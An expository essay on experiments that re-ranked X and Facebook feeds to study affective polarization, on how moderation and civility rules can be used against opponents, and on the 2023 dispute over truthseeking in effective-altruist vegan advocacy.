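Most people never vote on notes, but a ranking program sets the order in which they see posts. Outside researchers usually can't change that program, so for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension that reordered X feeds as people read them.

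A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts people normally saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part for ten days. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

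People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. Both shifts were close to the smallest the study could detect, and the plausible range for the warming was 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. In short surveys within the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, but these differences had disappeared by the end of the study. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

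Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and other academics worked with Meta to run several large studies on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking for three months. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, some saw about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a measurable effect on affective polarization.

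These results may be compatible, because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed can still include hostile posts, and people given one saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. A source that shares someone's politics may post mostly nonpolitical material, such as recipes. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by their content, regardless of who wrote them. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported that Facebook had temporarily changed its normal ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The comparison group in the Meta studies may therefore have had an unusually mild feed.

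However, platforms and users may simply differ. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, by Beckwith, summarizes Piccardi and colleagues' 2025 *Science* study for the journal's publisher. Beckwith quotes a warning by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok." Beckwith adds that nobody knows whether the change in feeling lasts.

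Re-ranking could have little effect on how much people use a platform. People who saw fewer hostile posts spent about as much time on X and shared about as much, although the study could have missed small differences. A bigger problem is that somebody has to define hostility. "Opposition to bipartisanship" was one of the eight features, and a person may have good reasons to oppose a particular deal between the parties. Re-ranking can also keep readers from seeing accurate information when it appears in an angry, biased post.

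In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a larger share of posts with biased evaluations of facts felt colder towards the other party at the end of the study. Such posts come closest to treating arguments as soldiers, but the study measured only people's feelings, not whether they judged arguments more fairly after a week without these posts.

### Using the rules against opponents

Once a community values fair reasoning, its members can attack opponents by accusing them of reasoning unfairly. The easiest accusation to make is motivated reasoning, because almost everyone has a motive. Suppose that 95% of people who make an unsound argument have some reason to want it to be true, and so do 90% of people who make a sound one. Learning that someone has a motive then multiplies the odds that their argument is unsound by only about 1.06. The accusation is still effective in a thread, because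 it moves the conversation from the argument to the person making it.

Banning accusations of motivated reasoning creates a different problem, because motivated reasoning is real and members may need to discuss it. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView forbid members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith and ask them to report it privately instead. This keeps the accusations out of the threads, but members have to trust the moderators' judgement. Critics could instead name the motives on every side, including their own, and then return to the argument. A supporter of the closure could say that the baker wants to save his shop, that she herself wants to have been right all year, and that the suppliers' timetable will show who has the better case.

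People can also use civility rules against critics. In Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment, participants thought that disrespectful writers made weaker arguments and knew less about politics, whether the writers used evidence or emotion. Getting a comment labelled as rude can therefore make its argument seem weaker without anyone answering it. Respect also improved replies more than any other feature, so abandoning civility rules would be a mistake, but it matters how evenly moderators enforce them.

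Uneven enforcement is hard to see one decision at a time. Suppose each camp in the town forum breaks the rule against sarcasm 20 times a month, and the moderators, who mostly favour the closure, remove 15 of the opponents' comments and 5 of the supporters'. All 20 removals follow the rule. But from the removal records, people could conclude that opponents are three times as rude, and they will treat that as a known fact in the next dispute. The moderators could check for this bias by having someone hide the names, reverse the side each comment takes, and ask them to decide again. This applies Galef's selective sceptic test to a month of decisions instead of one study.

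### The dispute over vegan advocacy

In September 2023 the writer Elizabeth van Nostrand published *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, about the response to her work on vegan nutrition. She had arranged nutritional tests for dozens of vegans and had written that a vegan diet involves trade-offs, including health costs for some people who don't manage it carefully. In the post, she argued that vegan advocates in effective altruism discouraged inconvenient questions, relied on poor sources and objected to her framing without disputing her facts. She said that in some long arguments, the other person turned out not to disagree with her claims at all.

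Anyone who thinks that factory farming is a moral catastrophe can see why an advocate might do this. If a post about iron deficiency gives a thousand readers an excuse to keep eating meat, many animals will suffer, while the few vegans it helps could have learned about iron privately. Advocates also hear exaggerated health worries from people who want a reason to keep eating meat, so some suspicion is reasonable. Asking for different framing can also be fair, for example if a writer reports deficiencies among vegans without saying how common they are among everyone else.

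Van Nostrand replied to this sort of defence that the motive was sympathetic but the advocates were still using arguments as means to an end. She wrote that a community can survive some of this, but each instance weakens its norms, and animals had gained a great deal from those norms. People in effective altruism go vegan far more often than the general public, and the movement's money has transformed work on farm animals. She thought this had happened because members were willing to consider on its merits the unwelcome argument that factory farming was an atrocity. Advocates who punished unwelcome arguments were therefore "using arguments as soldiers to destroy their own buildings". She added that she respected vegans' moral convictions and had tried and failed to find a vegan collaborator for the testing.

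Critics replied that her evidence was a selection of comments by a few people, which couldn't show how vegan advocates in general behave. This objection seems right about the title, which accuses a whole group and so gives its members a reason to defend each other. It is a weaker answer to the individual cases. If someone accepts that a health claim is true but asks her not to publish it, whether that request is reasonable doesn't depend on how many other people would make it.

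The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Someone who believes a claim but openly says it would be unwise to publicise it is making a judgement about consequences. They treat arguments as soldiers when they start calling the claim false, or its evidence weak, because it is unwelcome. Van Nostrand objected to both, because she thought a community that keeps true claims quiet will soon be unable to tell which claims are true. Her opponents could accept that danger and still think it smaller than the harm to animals.

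A fairer test of her charge would start with a random sample of discussions about vegan health, including claims that favour veganism. Readers who didn't know who wrote the comments could record how often advocates asked for better evidence for each kind of claim, and how often they accepted a sound point against their own side. The readers would have to do the same for other groups with a cause, because effective altruists who work on global health or AI may be just as protective of their arguments.
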